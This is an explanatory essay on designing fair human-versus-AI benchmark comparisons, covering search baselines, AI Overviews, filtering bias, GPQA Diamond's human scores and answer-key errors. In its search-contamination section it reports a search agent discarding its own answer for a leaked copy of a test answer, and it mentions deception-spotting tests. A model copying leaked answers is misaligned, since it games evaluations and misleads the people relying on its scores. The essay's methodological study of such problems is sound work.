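A score of 5.1% on the study's 60 questions is about three right answers. That is close to chance, since ticking statements at random would get about 6% of four-statement questions right and 3% of five-statement ones. The experts scored over four times as high in a third of the time or less.

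Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best guess and their confidence in it. They could stop early if they felt they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. Across the tests, scores hardly changed over time for people with AI-free search, but they rose on most tests for people who used models.

The most likely explanation is that the non-experts lacked the background to use what they found. One wrote that the available resources were "far too complex for me to understand". Another described having to start sifting through papers without any context. Extra reading time doesn't help much if the reader can't tell which papers are relevant.

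Low effort is another possible explanation. The ten participants earned $28 an hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little financial reason to work through a difficult paper. Zhang and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because it also gave people little reason to cheat by using a model. Low effort could also explain why the same people did much better with models under the same pay, since asking a model is easier than reading papers. The experts' scores are better evidence that knowledge mattered, although the experts were different people and may have had different motives.

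#### Comparing the non-experts with the experts

Non-experts with models scored higher than experts on the virology test, but they also had three to six times as long per question. The 5.5-point gap might have been smaller, or disappeared, if the experts had also had 90 minutes. The sample of ten people is also too small to show much about non-experts in general. On a separate molecular biology test, the experts scored higher, with 32.5% against 25.3%.

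The uplift is much harder to explain away. Zhang and colleagues report that, across all the tests, people with models were 4.16 times more accurate. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, not the percentages. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large improvement, by a factor of about 3.4.

Models working alone often did better than people using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while non-experts using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the suite that includes LitQA2, models alone scored 60.5% and non-experts using them scored 42.2%. An exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, where people with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants found some of that test's questions posted in full online, so the researchers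 stopped collecting data on it early.

Both groups were overconfident. When people said they were 100% sure, they were right about 35% of the time with AI-free search and about 45% of the time with models. This is a problem for any baseline that lets people stop when they feel confident, because many will stop with a wrong answer.

### Recording accuracy over time

Extra time helps most when the answer is on a page that the person can recognise and understand. BearCubs and VeriWeb mostly have questions of this kind, and a short time limit greatly lowers human scores on them. Extra time helps less when people need background knowledge to understand the question or judge the sources. In Levine and Mehrotra's study, 21 primary care physicians diagnosed 95.7% of the cases correctly without using the internet, while lay people diagnosed 54.0% correctly after searching.

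It isn't always obvious in advance which of the two kinds a question is. One of the longer tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study came with a published paper that contained much of the necessary information. On that task, people with only the internet scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These participants had technical training, so they were better prepared than the ten who took the virology test. But the result suggests that some apparent gaps in knowledge are failures to find the right source.

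A test builder can find out by drawing an accuracy-by-time curve, which shows the share of questions that people would have got right if they had stopped at each point. The method is simple:

1. **Ask for a best guess and a confidence rating at fixed times.** For ordinary search questions, 2, 5, 15 and 30 minutes would work well. Zhang and colleagues' 30-minute intervals suit long tasks, but every search in BearCubs was over before the first of those checkpoints.

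2. **Carry answers forward.** If someone finishes after four minutes, their answer should also count at 5, 15 and 30 minutes. Otherwise, the later points will include only the people who are still stuck, and accuracy will seem to fall with time. In BearCubs, wrong answers took longer than right ones on average (5 minutes 44 seconds against 4 minutes 24 seconds), probably because harder questions take longer and are also easier to get wrong.

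3. **Mark the model's score on the curve.** On the BearCubs estimates above, ChatGPT Agent's 65.8% matches people who have about six and a half minutes per question. This is more informative than saying that the agent lost to humans, and it lets readers choose the amount of human effort that matters to them.

4. **Test whether a flat curve reflects low effort.** Offer a randomly chosen half of the participants a large bonus for correct answers. If their curve rises and the other half's doesn't, the problem was motivation. If both stay flat, missing knowledge is the more likely cause.

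5. **Check whether the checkpoints affect the result.** Writing down an early guess may make people cling to it, as it may have done in Levine and Mehrotra's study. A second randomly chosen group can work without checkpoints and give only a final answer. If this group scores noticeably higher, the interim guesses are holding people back, and its score is the better baseline.

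## Defining what counts as a search engine

In 2021, when a graduate student answered TruthfulQA questions for Lin and colleagues, a search engine mainly returned links and short extracts from web pages. Today, a Google results page often opens with an AI Overview, a summary written by one of Google's Gemini language models. "A person with Google" may therefore be reading a model's answer, and a test builder has to decide whether to allow that.

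### How common the summaries are

The share of searches that produce an AI Overview depends on what people search for. In March 2025, it was about 18% of 68,879 searches by 900 US adults, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) found Overviews on about 42% of the searches they recorded from paid US participants in January and February 2026. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that the US share with an Overview rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were the same, this rise can't reflect a change in what people type.

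Test questions attract Overviews more often than everyday searches. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025. An Overview appeared on 51.5% of a representative set of real searches, but on 89.9% of queries phrased as questions. Cutting questions down to keywords lowered the share only modestly, from 86.2% to 76.5% in one set of 1,000 questions. A participant who pastes a test question into Google will therefore see a model's answer most of the time.

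Whether a participant sees AI Overviews also depends on their country. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews had reached 229 countries by 2025, but Iceland got them on only 7.4% of queries and France didn't get them. They arrived in France on 22 July 2026 (L'Internaute, *AI Overviews*, 2026). Google also offers AI Mode, a chat-style version of its search engine, which accounted for 6.8% of searches in one analytics firm's data for October 2026 (Goodwin, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, 2026).

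### How they change what people read

Agarwal and Sen tested the effect with a browser extension that hid Overviews from 374 randomly chosen people and left them visible for 396 others. On searches where Google supplied an Overview, people who could see it clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, against 0.61 for people who couldn't. Of these searches, 72% ended without any such click when the Overview was visible, compared with 54% when it was hidden. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their searches.

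*An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded where 36 people looked on copies of Google results pages. On average, they spent 27 seconds on the AI Overview and 15 seconds on the ten ordinary results, though those results contained 2.8 times as many words. The participants were mostly young and highly educated, and the researchers had removed the Overviews' source links, so the exact times may not apply elsewhere.

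When Google shows an AI Overview, the Overview appears above all the ordinary results more than 80% of the time, so someone doing a cursory search will often stop at the model's answer.

### How often they are right

The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times. It ran Google searches on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, and used a language model to mark the Overviews. People checked a small sample of the marks. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

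Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second point matters little here, because questions in a knowledge test resemble SimpleQA more than everyday searches. The 91% is still only a rough guide to other tests. It could be too low for easier ones, because OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that at least one model had failed. It could also be too high, because SimpleQA's answers are online, where an Overview might pick them up. It also doesn't cover all 4,326 questions, because Oumi left out Overviews whose cited passages it couldn't find.

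Only 39% of the February Overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. This standard is strict, because an Overview fails if even one claim is unsupported. Still, a participant who clicks through to check a correct Overview will often be unable to confirm all of it.

### What an unfiltered baseline measures

If participants can read Google's AI Overviews, their score partly reflects another language model's answers. Suppose people get 70% of a 100-question test right when they search without AI. Suppose also that ordinary Google shows an Overview for 90 of the questions, and that people accept it without further searching on half of those. If the Overviews are right 91% of the time, people get about 41 of those 45 questions right. They search for the other 55 themselves and get 70% of them right, or 38.5, which brings the total to just over 79%. A model that scores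 75% would then outscore people searching without AI but not people using ordinary Google.

Overviews can also lower the human score if they are less accurate than the people who would otherwise have kept searching. For example, if the questions are harder and the Overviews are right only half the time, the same calculation gives 61%.

An unfiltered baseline also goes out of date as Google changes its model. Oumi measured a 6-point rise in only four months. Two participants who type the same query on the same day may still see different summaries, since Grossman and colleagues found that Overviews varied more between repeated searches than ordinary results did. In an uplift study, Overviews give the internet-only group some of the help that the study is meant to measure, so the uplift will probably look smaller.

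### Making search AI-free

Google has no setting that turns Overviews off completely. Test builders have four main ways to remove them, and all of them leak.

| Method | What it removes | Main leak |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | Only what people choose to avoid | The summary appears anyway |
| "Web" tab | Overviews and some older features | One click brings back the full page |
| Browser extension | Overviews in one browser | Other browsers, phones and chatbots |
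| Device and network blocks | Whatever the filter recognises | Personal phones with mobile data |

Instructions are easy to give but hard to enforce. Skarlinski and colleagues asked biologists not to use AI tools in 2024 and could not enforce this even then. Now even an honest participant may accidentally read an AI summary in the search results. According to Corbett's *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (2026), typing "-ai" at the end of a query removes the summary. However, people have to remember to do this every time, and it works badly when the question is about AI.

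The "Web" tab shows only links to web pages, and Zhang and colleagues' biology study used it for AI-free search. Corbett explains how to make it the default in Chrome by adding "udm=14" to the search address, though participants can still switch back to the full page. The tab also removes top news stories and the fact panels that draw on sources such as Wikipedia. Google had these panels long before Overviews, so people who use the tab have slightly less help than a searcher had in 2021.

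Agarwal and Sen's browser extension removes only the AI Overview and moves the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of its users noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension also records the pages people visit, so researchers can check for chatbot use in that browser, but it worked only in Chrome on a desktop computer. It sent a third group to AI Mode for every search, and many people in that group installed other extensions to get back to ordinary results. Baseline participants who could earn a bonus might make a similar effort to get an AI answer.

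Blocks on the device or network are harder to get around. Los Angeles schools disabled Google's AI Overviews on school devices in November 2026 (PBS News, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access*, 2026), using a third-party filter (Bonggolto, *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns*, 2026). Blocking chatbot websites on the network, as researchers did in a wet-lab trial with novices, does not remove Overviews, because they appear on the same page as the search results.

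Google may not allow such filters everywhere. *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Google plans to withdraw its search engine from schools that refuse AI Overviews. That policy doesn't cover research studies, but any filter could fail when Google redesigns its results page, so researchers should test theirs with a few questions before each session.

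The safest arrangement is a browser extension on a supervised computer, with chatbots blocked on the network and personal phones out of reach. This still can't remove model-written text published on ordinary websites.

### When to leave the summaries in

Unfiltered search is the right choice when the claim is about what people can do today. If a company says its chatbot gives better health answers than a search engine, the customers' alternative is Google with AI Overviews. If researchers removed the Overviews, they would be comparing the chatbot with a service that most customers no longer use.

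AI-free search is the better choice for a claim about what people can find without a language model, or for a comparison with baselines from before 2024. An uplift study also needs it for the control group if the study measures what models add to the web. If the study measures what a new model adds to the tools people already have, the control group should keep AI Overviews.

With enough participants, a builder can hide Overviews from a randomly chosen half. The difference between the two halves' scores is an estimate of how much the Overviews contributed. For the half that could see Overviews, the report should give the dates, the country and the share of questions on which one appeared.

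### When the test turns up in the results

Search-time contamination occurs when search results include a test question together with its answer, so the person or model searching can copy the answer instead of working it out.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents for this on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, and recorded every source the agents retrieved. A question counted as contaminated if one of those sources was a copy of it on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2 to 4% in GPQA. In one case, an agent compared its own answer with the leaked one and chose the leaked one.

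The agents mostly did better on contaminated questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points on 3% of a test, the overall score would fall by about half a point. That is too small to explain a large lead over people, but it could change which of two closely matched models scores higher.

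The total effect of leaked answers may be larger, because Hugging Face isn't their only possible source. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell. Some of the excluded pages may have contained leaked answers, but others may just have been useful. GPQA scores hardly changed under any of these restrictions, even when the agents couldn't search at all. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the problem also depends on the search tool.

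People can find leaked questions too, as some participants did in the PaperQA2 study and in Zhang and colleagues' study. Before a test starts, the builder should search for the exact wording of every question. During the test, the builder should bar people and models from the same websites. If leaked questions turn up anyway, the builder should drop them for both groups.

### Giving both sides the same tools

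Either side can work with or without search, which gives four possible comparisons:

| | Model from memory | Model with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Person from memory** | Compares what each already knows | Gives the model a large advantage on anything it can look up |
| **Person with search** | Tests whether asking the model can replace a search | Compares how well each finds answers, if their tools are similar |

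TruthfulQA compared a person who could search with a model that couldn't. This comparison is unequal, but it is a sensible test for someone choosing between a search engine and an offline chatbot. The opposite comparison, between a person working from memory and a model with search, is much less useful unless the person would have to work without sources, as in a closed-book exam.

PaperQA2 and BearCubs let both people and models search, but the two sides can have different search tools. A person may have a browser, a university's journal subscriptions and Google's AI Overviews, while a model may have a program that returns ten links and the text of any page it opens. To make the tools more alike, a benchmark builder could give people a plain results page that runs on the same search service as the model's. Both would then see the same links, and no Overview would appear, but the test would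 be a less realistic measure of how people search.

The best design tests both people and models on the same questions, with and without search. This shows how much each gains from searching, and whether a model's lead comes from finding more when it searches or from being able to answer more without it.

### How much of a search score is memory

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models without search tools on four benchmarks used to test search agents, and counted a question as solved if any of four tries was right. The models solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to require long browsing, the best model was MiniMax M2.5, which solved 44.5%.

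Allowing four tries raises the score. MiniMax M2.5's average on a single try would be between about 11%, if it got each of those questions right only once, and 44.5%, if it did so every time. Either way, the model could answer a good part of the test from memory or by guessing, although the test was supposed to require searching.

Two models can have similar scores with search even though search helps one much more than the other. Within four tries, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% of BrowseComp with search, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 69.8%. Without search, they solved 44.5% and 20.4%, so search added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 49.4 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

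The gain from search depends on more than search skill, because bad results can lead a model away from a correct answer it would have given without searching. In another test, six models searched a fixed library from which the builders had removed every document that supported the right answer. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search.

To reduce the role of memory, the builders wrote 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. No model got more than 2% of these right without search. The builders also recruited people to answer questions from both benchmarks using only web search, and required them to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

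| | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| People with search | 30% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 with search | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 with search | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 with search | 60.4% | 28.0% |

The model scores in this table are averages over four tries. GPT-5.4's lead over people shrank from 42 points to 12, and MiniMax M2.5 went from 30 points ahead to 3 points behind. Since people did equally well on both benchmarks, the new questions were probably not much harder to search for. Memory most likely explains most of the drop, although the models' search tool may also have been worse than the people's at finding recent pages.

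The human scores also have weaknesses. The builders threw out any new question that one of three people solved within 30 minutes, which lowers the human scores. The paper's main text describes the tool people used only as "web search", which in 2026 could include AI Overviews. These are reasons to be cautious about GPT-5.4's 12-point lead, but they don't explain why the models' scores fell so much from one benchmark to the other.

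Later models will also be able to answer the new questions from memory, because they can learn those facts in training. Anyone who uses an older set should first test the model on it without search. If the model does well, they need newer questions, or must at least report its scores with and without search.

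## Choosing questions without fixing the result in advance

Suppose a test builder asks people to search for the answers to 1,000 questions and keeps only the questions that most of them missed. Their score on the kept questions will be low however capable they are, because the builder has thrown out most of their right answers. The same kind of selection effect lowered GPT-3's score on TruthfulQA. Builders of difficult tests have a good reason to filter, since they learn little from easy questions, but it is a mistake to publish the score of the people whose answers were used for filtering as the human baseline.

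### What a filter does to the score

Suppose each non-expert has a 40% chance of getting any question right. Three of them try every question, and the builder keeps it if at most one succeeds. The chance that nobody succeeds is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly one does is 3 × 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.432, so the builder keeps 64.8% of the questions.

On a question with one success, a third of the answers are right, so the recorded score on the kept questions is (0.432 ÷ 3) ÷ 0.648, or 22%. New people would still get 40% of these questions right, because they are no harder than the ones the builder threw out. A model that scored 35% would therefore be above the recorded baseline but below the new people's score.

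Real questions vary in difficulty, so a filter usually does make the test harder. Suppose people have a 20% chance on half of the questions and a 60% chance on the other half. The filter keeps 90% of the harder questions but only 35% of the easier ones:

| | Average before filtering | Recorded score on kept questions | New people on kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions equally hard | 40% | 22% | 40% |
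| Half hard, half easier | 40% | 18% | 31% |

In the second case, the recorded score falls by 22 points. About 9 points reflect harder questions, and the other 13 come from treating the filtering group's unlucky wrong answers as inability to answer.

Filtering questions against a model, by contrast, makes that model look too weak compared with people. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models in turn to remove easy questions from four tests. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After one of the strongest models had filtered the questions, none scored above 45%. Filtering lowered all the models' scores, especially that of the model used as the filter, and the ranking of the others changed with the choice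 of filter.

Four models screened the questions in *ARCH-B* (2026). Other models were right 28.65% of the time on the 33 questions that all four failed, and 41% of the time on the 77 that exactly one of the four got right. The screening models averaged 25% on those 77 by definition, and the others may have scored higher because they were better models. But the others also did worst on the questions that all four had failed, so the screening did find questions that are hard for models in general.

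### Measuring with different people

The remedy is to filter questions with one group and measure another. For its human score, *ARCH-B* used models to screen the questions, then collected 16 to 18 responses to each from people recruited online. When comparing models, a builder should leave out those that screened the questions or mark their scores as too low. The builder should also be wary of scores from closely related models, because Phang and colleagues found that filtering especially lowered the scores of models built from the same base model as the filtering model.

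A builder who can't recruit a second group can hold back some of the first group's answers. If four people try each question, the builder picks one of them at random before anyone answers, uses the other three people's answers to decide whether to keep the question, and counts only the chosen person's answer towards the baseline. That answer then has no influence on whether the question is kept. This method requires one extra attempt per question.

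### GPQA and its five human scores

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA in 2023 from multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other experts in the same field tried each question, as did three non-experts, who were specialists in other fields and could use the web freely.

The non-experts scored about 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. If they guessed at random whenever they couldn't find the answer, they found it on about 12% of the questions (12% plus a quarter of the remaining 88% is 34%). This result is the basis for the name "Google-proof".

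Low effort probably doesn't explain the non-experts' 34%. Rein says they spent over 35 minutes per question on average, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the whole dataset cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's own salary. Rein roughly estimates that each question takes two hours of skilled work, with 30 minutes for writing it, 15 for each expert check and 20 for each non-expert attempt. The 34% is one of the better search-assisted baselines available, although it predates Google's AI Overviews.

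Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions filtered by how experts and non-experts answered them. A question qualified only if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both experts got it right or one did and the other made a clear mistake. This filter lowered the recorded non-expert score and raised the recorded expert score.

| Human score | Who | Questions |
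|---|---|---|
| 34% | Non-experts with web access | Full set, before filtering |
| 65% | Experts | Full set, before filtering |
| 74% | The same experts, leaving out slips they recognised | Full set, before filtering |
| 81.2% | The experts whose answers helped select the questions | Diamond |
| Just under 70% | Experts recruited later by OpenAI | Diamond |

Published comparisons often mix up these figures. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the 65% and 34% as scores on Diamond. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a set of ready-made model tests, gives a Diamond baseline of 69.7%. It credits that number to the original paper, but the number matches the score of OpenAI's later experts.

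None of the five is a score for new non-experts on Diamond. If everyone had a 34% chance on every question, the filtering group's recorded score would be about 20%, which is worse than guessing. New non-experts would probably score above 20% but no higher than 34%, since the filter tends to keep the harder questions. Testing them would be fairly cheap, at about $11,600 for one new attempt at each of the 198 questions, assuming 35 minutes per attempt and $100 an hour.

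OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. That is 11 points below the experts who had helped select the questions. Selection probably explains some of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because OpenAI's announcement omits how many experts took part, how long they had and whether they could search.

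Which model first beat the experts depends on that 11-point difference. OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3% on a single attempt in September 2024, and the company announced that it had surpassed human experts, though it cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". Stanford HAI uses the 81.2% baseline and names o3, which scored 87.7% later that year, as the first. OpenAI's comparison is fairer because its experts had no part in choosing the questions.

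### What GPQA can still measure

The argument over o1 is now out of date. The *Claude 3 Model Card* reported a score of 50.4% on Diamond for Anthropic's best model in early 2024. By October 2026, the highest score Artificial Analysis listed was 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra. That is far above every human figure in the table, so the choice of baseline no longer affects whether the best model outscores people.

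A score of 96.3% means about seven wrong answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 95.3% means about nine. A difference of two questions is almost no evidence of which model knows more science. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026), and Artificial Analysis' current index leaves it out (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

A model can still score poorly on GPQA Diamond if it is weak or spends little time on the test. In December 2025, Inspect Evals recorded 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, which took 70 minutes to complete the test, and 65.2% for GPT-5.1, which took two minutes.

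To compare the strongest models with people, builders need different tasks. Epoch AI suggests tasks that involve images, take much longer, have no simple answer key, or are beyond human experts. In an informal trial it reported in May 2026, models had to use an IKEA manual and a photograph of the labelled parts to identify the step in which each part first appears. The best model got about 40% right. Epoch AI's equally informal tests suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. Models may have improved since then, but tasks like this show that a question can separate people from models without being academically difficult.

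### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some questions have an error in the answer key, more than one right answer, or no right answer. A person who searches carefully and finds the truth can lose a mark for it on these questions.

Rein and colleagues used agreement between experts to estimate how common such questions were. On the full set, experts chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions could be flawed. They then read all the experts' responses and found that in about a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had described making a mistake. Counting those questions as sound raises agreement to 74%.

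Rein estimates that knowledge of science alone would produce a score of at most 74% on the full set. A model that got every sound question right and guessed at random on the other 26% would score 80.5%. If a model does much better than that, Rein argues, it may be getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. A model trained on many repetitions of a common misconception may choose the same wrong answer as a writer who relied on it.

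The argument is sound, but 74% is probably too low a ceiling, because some experts must have been wrong without realising it, and their errors count against good questions. A flawed question can also be answerable. One physics question had incorrect wording and an error in a formula, but one of the experts still chose the intended option, and a physicist later told Rein that it could be worked out from the other conditions.

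The 74% figure shouldn't be applied to Diamond, because the filter removed most of the questions on which experts disagreed. Rein puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%, and guesses that it is near the top of that range. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions as suspicious because weak models answered them almost at random while stronger ones settled on the same option, which the key marks as wrong. That could mean that the key is wrong or that the wrong option is very tempting. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a check of three Diamond questions by hand. One had independent support for a different answer, one was ambiguous, and one repeated a wrong option.

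The top models miss only about seven questions, so even a few errors in the answer key matter. A tester can check whether a model is predicting the question writers' mistakes by looking at its answers to questions whose keys are known to be wrong. If it usually gives the key's wrong answer, it has either learned to make the same mistakes or memorised a leaked copy of the test. If it usually gives the correct answer, its real score is higher than the published one.

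#### How hard tests collect bad questions

Filtering for difficulty raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of a builder's questions have a wrong key, and a model gets 90% of the sound questions right and none of the faulty ones. If the builder keeps only the questions the model fails, the finished test contains sound questions equal to 9.5% of the original set and faulty ones equal to 5%, so more than a third of it is faulty. Phang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when their filter kept too many questions on which the human labellers had disagreed.

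Humanity's Last Exam was open to the same problem because its builders tested questions on leading models and kept those the models failed. FutureHouse found that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

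Test builders can also badly underestimate their own errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's test of very difficult mathematics, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. A later audit corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models' scores rose, though their ranking stayed much the same. The stable ranking is less reassuring for a comparison with people, which depends on the scores themselves.

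Checking a random sample of the answer key takes less work than checking all of it, and the result can be used to estimate a ceiling on models' scores. *TamilEOT* (2026), a test of whether a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, divides its recordings into undisputed ones (62.3%) and disputed ones (37.7%). A listener checked a sample and found that 99.3% of the undisputed labels and 93.5% of the disputed ones were right. Weighted by group size, these figures give an overall label accuracy of 97.1%, so a model that scored much higher would have to match some of the wrong labels.

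Checking the answer key can introduce a selection effect. Suppose the key is wrong on ten questions, and the model gave the true answer to six of them and the key's wrong answer to four. A builder who reviews only the answers marked wrong will add six marks to the model's score. Reviewing every question would also remove four, for a net gain of two. Using models to flag suspicious questions is efficient, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that helped an expert find 16 invalid questions that remained after an earlier revision. But the builder should add a random sample to the flagged questions, hide everyone's answers from the reviewer, and rescore people and models with the same corrected key.

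### Sampling questions from real use

A test with a perfect answer key and a fair human baseline can still be a poor guide to ordinary use. LitQA2's builders looked for facts that appear in only one paper, whereas most questions people ask have answers in many places. Few people ask advanced science questions like GPQA's. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) estimates that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, which is well under 1% of its users.

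If the claim is about everyday use, the questions should be a random sample of what people ask, drawn from a source such as a month of searches or chatbot conversations with personal details removed. Asking crowd workers to invent realistic questions is easier, but Anthropic acknowledged that scenarios written this way for Claude 3 were not fully representative of real use.

A purely random sample will contain few difficult questions. The builder can deliberately include more of them, as long as the final score gives each type its real share. In this invented example, people and a model answer 100 questions of each type:

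| Type of question | Share of real use | People with search | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Specialised | 15% | 60% | 80% |
| Very hard | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| **Average, counting types equally** | | 60% | 80% |
| **Average, weighted by real use** | | 82.5% | 87.5% |

The model's lead can be calculated as either 20 points or 5 points from the same answers. Both figures are correct, but only the 5-point lead describes what a typical user would notice.

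Many real questions have no short right answer, as Epoch AI points out. Advice on how to word a difficult email, for example, can't be marked against a key. If the builder draws 1,000 real questions and can mark only 400, the result applies only to that 40%, and the report should give this percentage and describe the questions left out. The builder should decide which questions can be marked before anyone answers them, so that mistakes by the people or the model don't influence the choice.

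When a random sample isn't possible, it is better to say so. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) reports that its 20 pilot questions were the first 20 in the file, used to reduce the amount of checking, with no attempt to balance subjects. A reader who knows this won't mistake a score on those 20 for a score on the subject as a whole.

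## Scoring both sides and reporting the comparison

A test builder has to mark the answers and turn them into one score for people and another for the model. The marking and scoring rules can change the size of the gap and sometimes which side leads, so the builder should write them down before seeing any answers.

### Marking people and models alike

1. **Use the same questions.** If people answer only some of the questions, calculate the model's score on those questions too.

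2. **Use the same answer format.** In *HumanVQA*, people who chose from a test's original two to five options scored 16 to 21 points lower than people who chose from only two. Models lost 18 to 26 points. Since both lost a similar amount, either format would do for a comparison, but testing people on one and models on the other would shift the gap by about 20 points.

3. **Hide who wrote each answer.** A grader who expects the model to be right may give it the benefit of the doubt. Builders can mix the answers in random order and remove giveaways such as headings and bullet points. To check that this worked, they can ask graders to guess who wrote each answer. If half the answers are human and graders guess correctly much more than half the time, the marking wasn't really blind.

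4. **Check automatic graders on both kinds of answer.** Language models that mark answers sometimes favour their own model family, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They may also misread people's typos and abbreviations. Suppose people and a model both answer 80% of questions correctly, but the grader rejects 6% of the people's right answers and only 1% of the model's. The scores become 75% and 79%, and the model gains a lead that doesn't exist. A person should re-mark a random sample from each side.

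5. **Decide what abstention is worth.** Participants and the model both need to know this before they start, because it affects whether they should guess.

### One person, several people and several tries

A human score of 62% could be the average for individuals, the result of a vote among three people, or the best person's score. A model's score can likewise come from one try per question or from several. A fair comparison combines the answers in the same way on both sides:

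| Human score | Matching model score | Whose situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of individuals | Average of single tries | Someone who asks once |
| Most common answer among three people | Most common answer in three tries | A small team that votes |
| Right if any of three people is right | Right if any of three tries is right | Someone who can recognise the right answer on sight |

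Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected three to five answers to each question from people they recruited online. They also collected 20 answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and used the most common one. Four of their nine tests show how much the human score depends on pooling:

| Test | Questions | Individuals | Majority of people | Model, 20 answers pooled |
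|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 180 | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 88 | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Hidden Agenda (spotting deception) | 60 | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (spotting deception) | 64 | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

On FACTS Search, the model leads individuals by 28 points and their majority vote by 17. On Hidden Agenda, it beats individuals but loses to the majority vote by one question (81.7% to 83.3%). Voting didn't help on SHADE-Arena because people were wrong more often than right, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most voters make.

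The best person's score is partly luck, so using it as a baseline tends to overstate how good that person is. Suppose twelve people each answer 50 questions, and each has a 62% chance of getting any question right. On average, the highest of their twelve scores will be about 73%. To measure how well the best person does, a builder should pick that person using half of the questions and report their score on the other half.

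Giving a model several tries at each question is fine if the builder averages the results, and it makes the score more reliable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that averaging four tries per question halves the variance of the model's score if its chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Counting a question as solved if any try succeeds overstates how well the model would do for a user who asks once. A model with a 50% chance on each independent try would solve 94% of questions within four tries, but that user would still get a wrong answer half the time.

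### How uncertain the scores are

A 95% confidence interval is a range around a score, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Its width depends on the standard error, the typical size of the score's random error. When the score is the share p of n independent questions answered correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and the usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the score.

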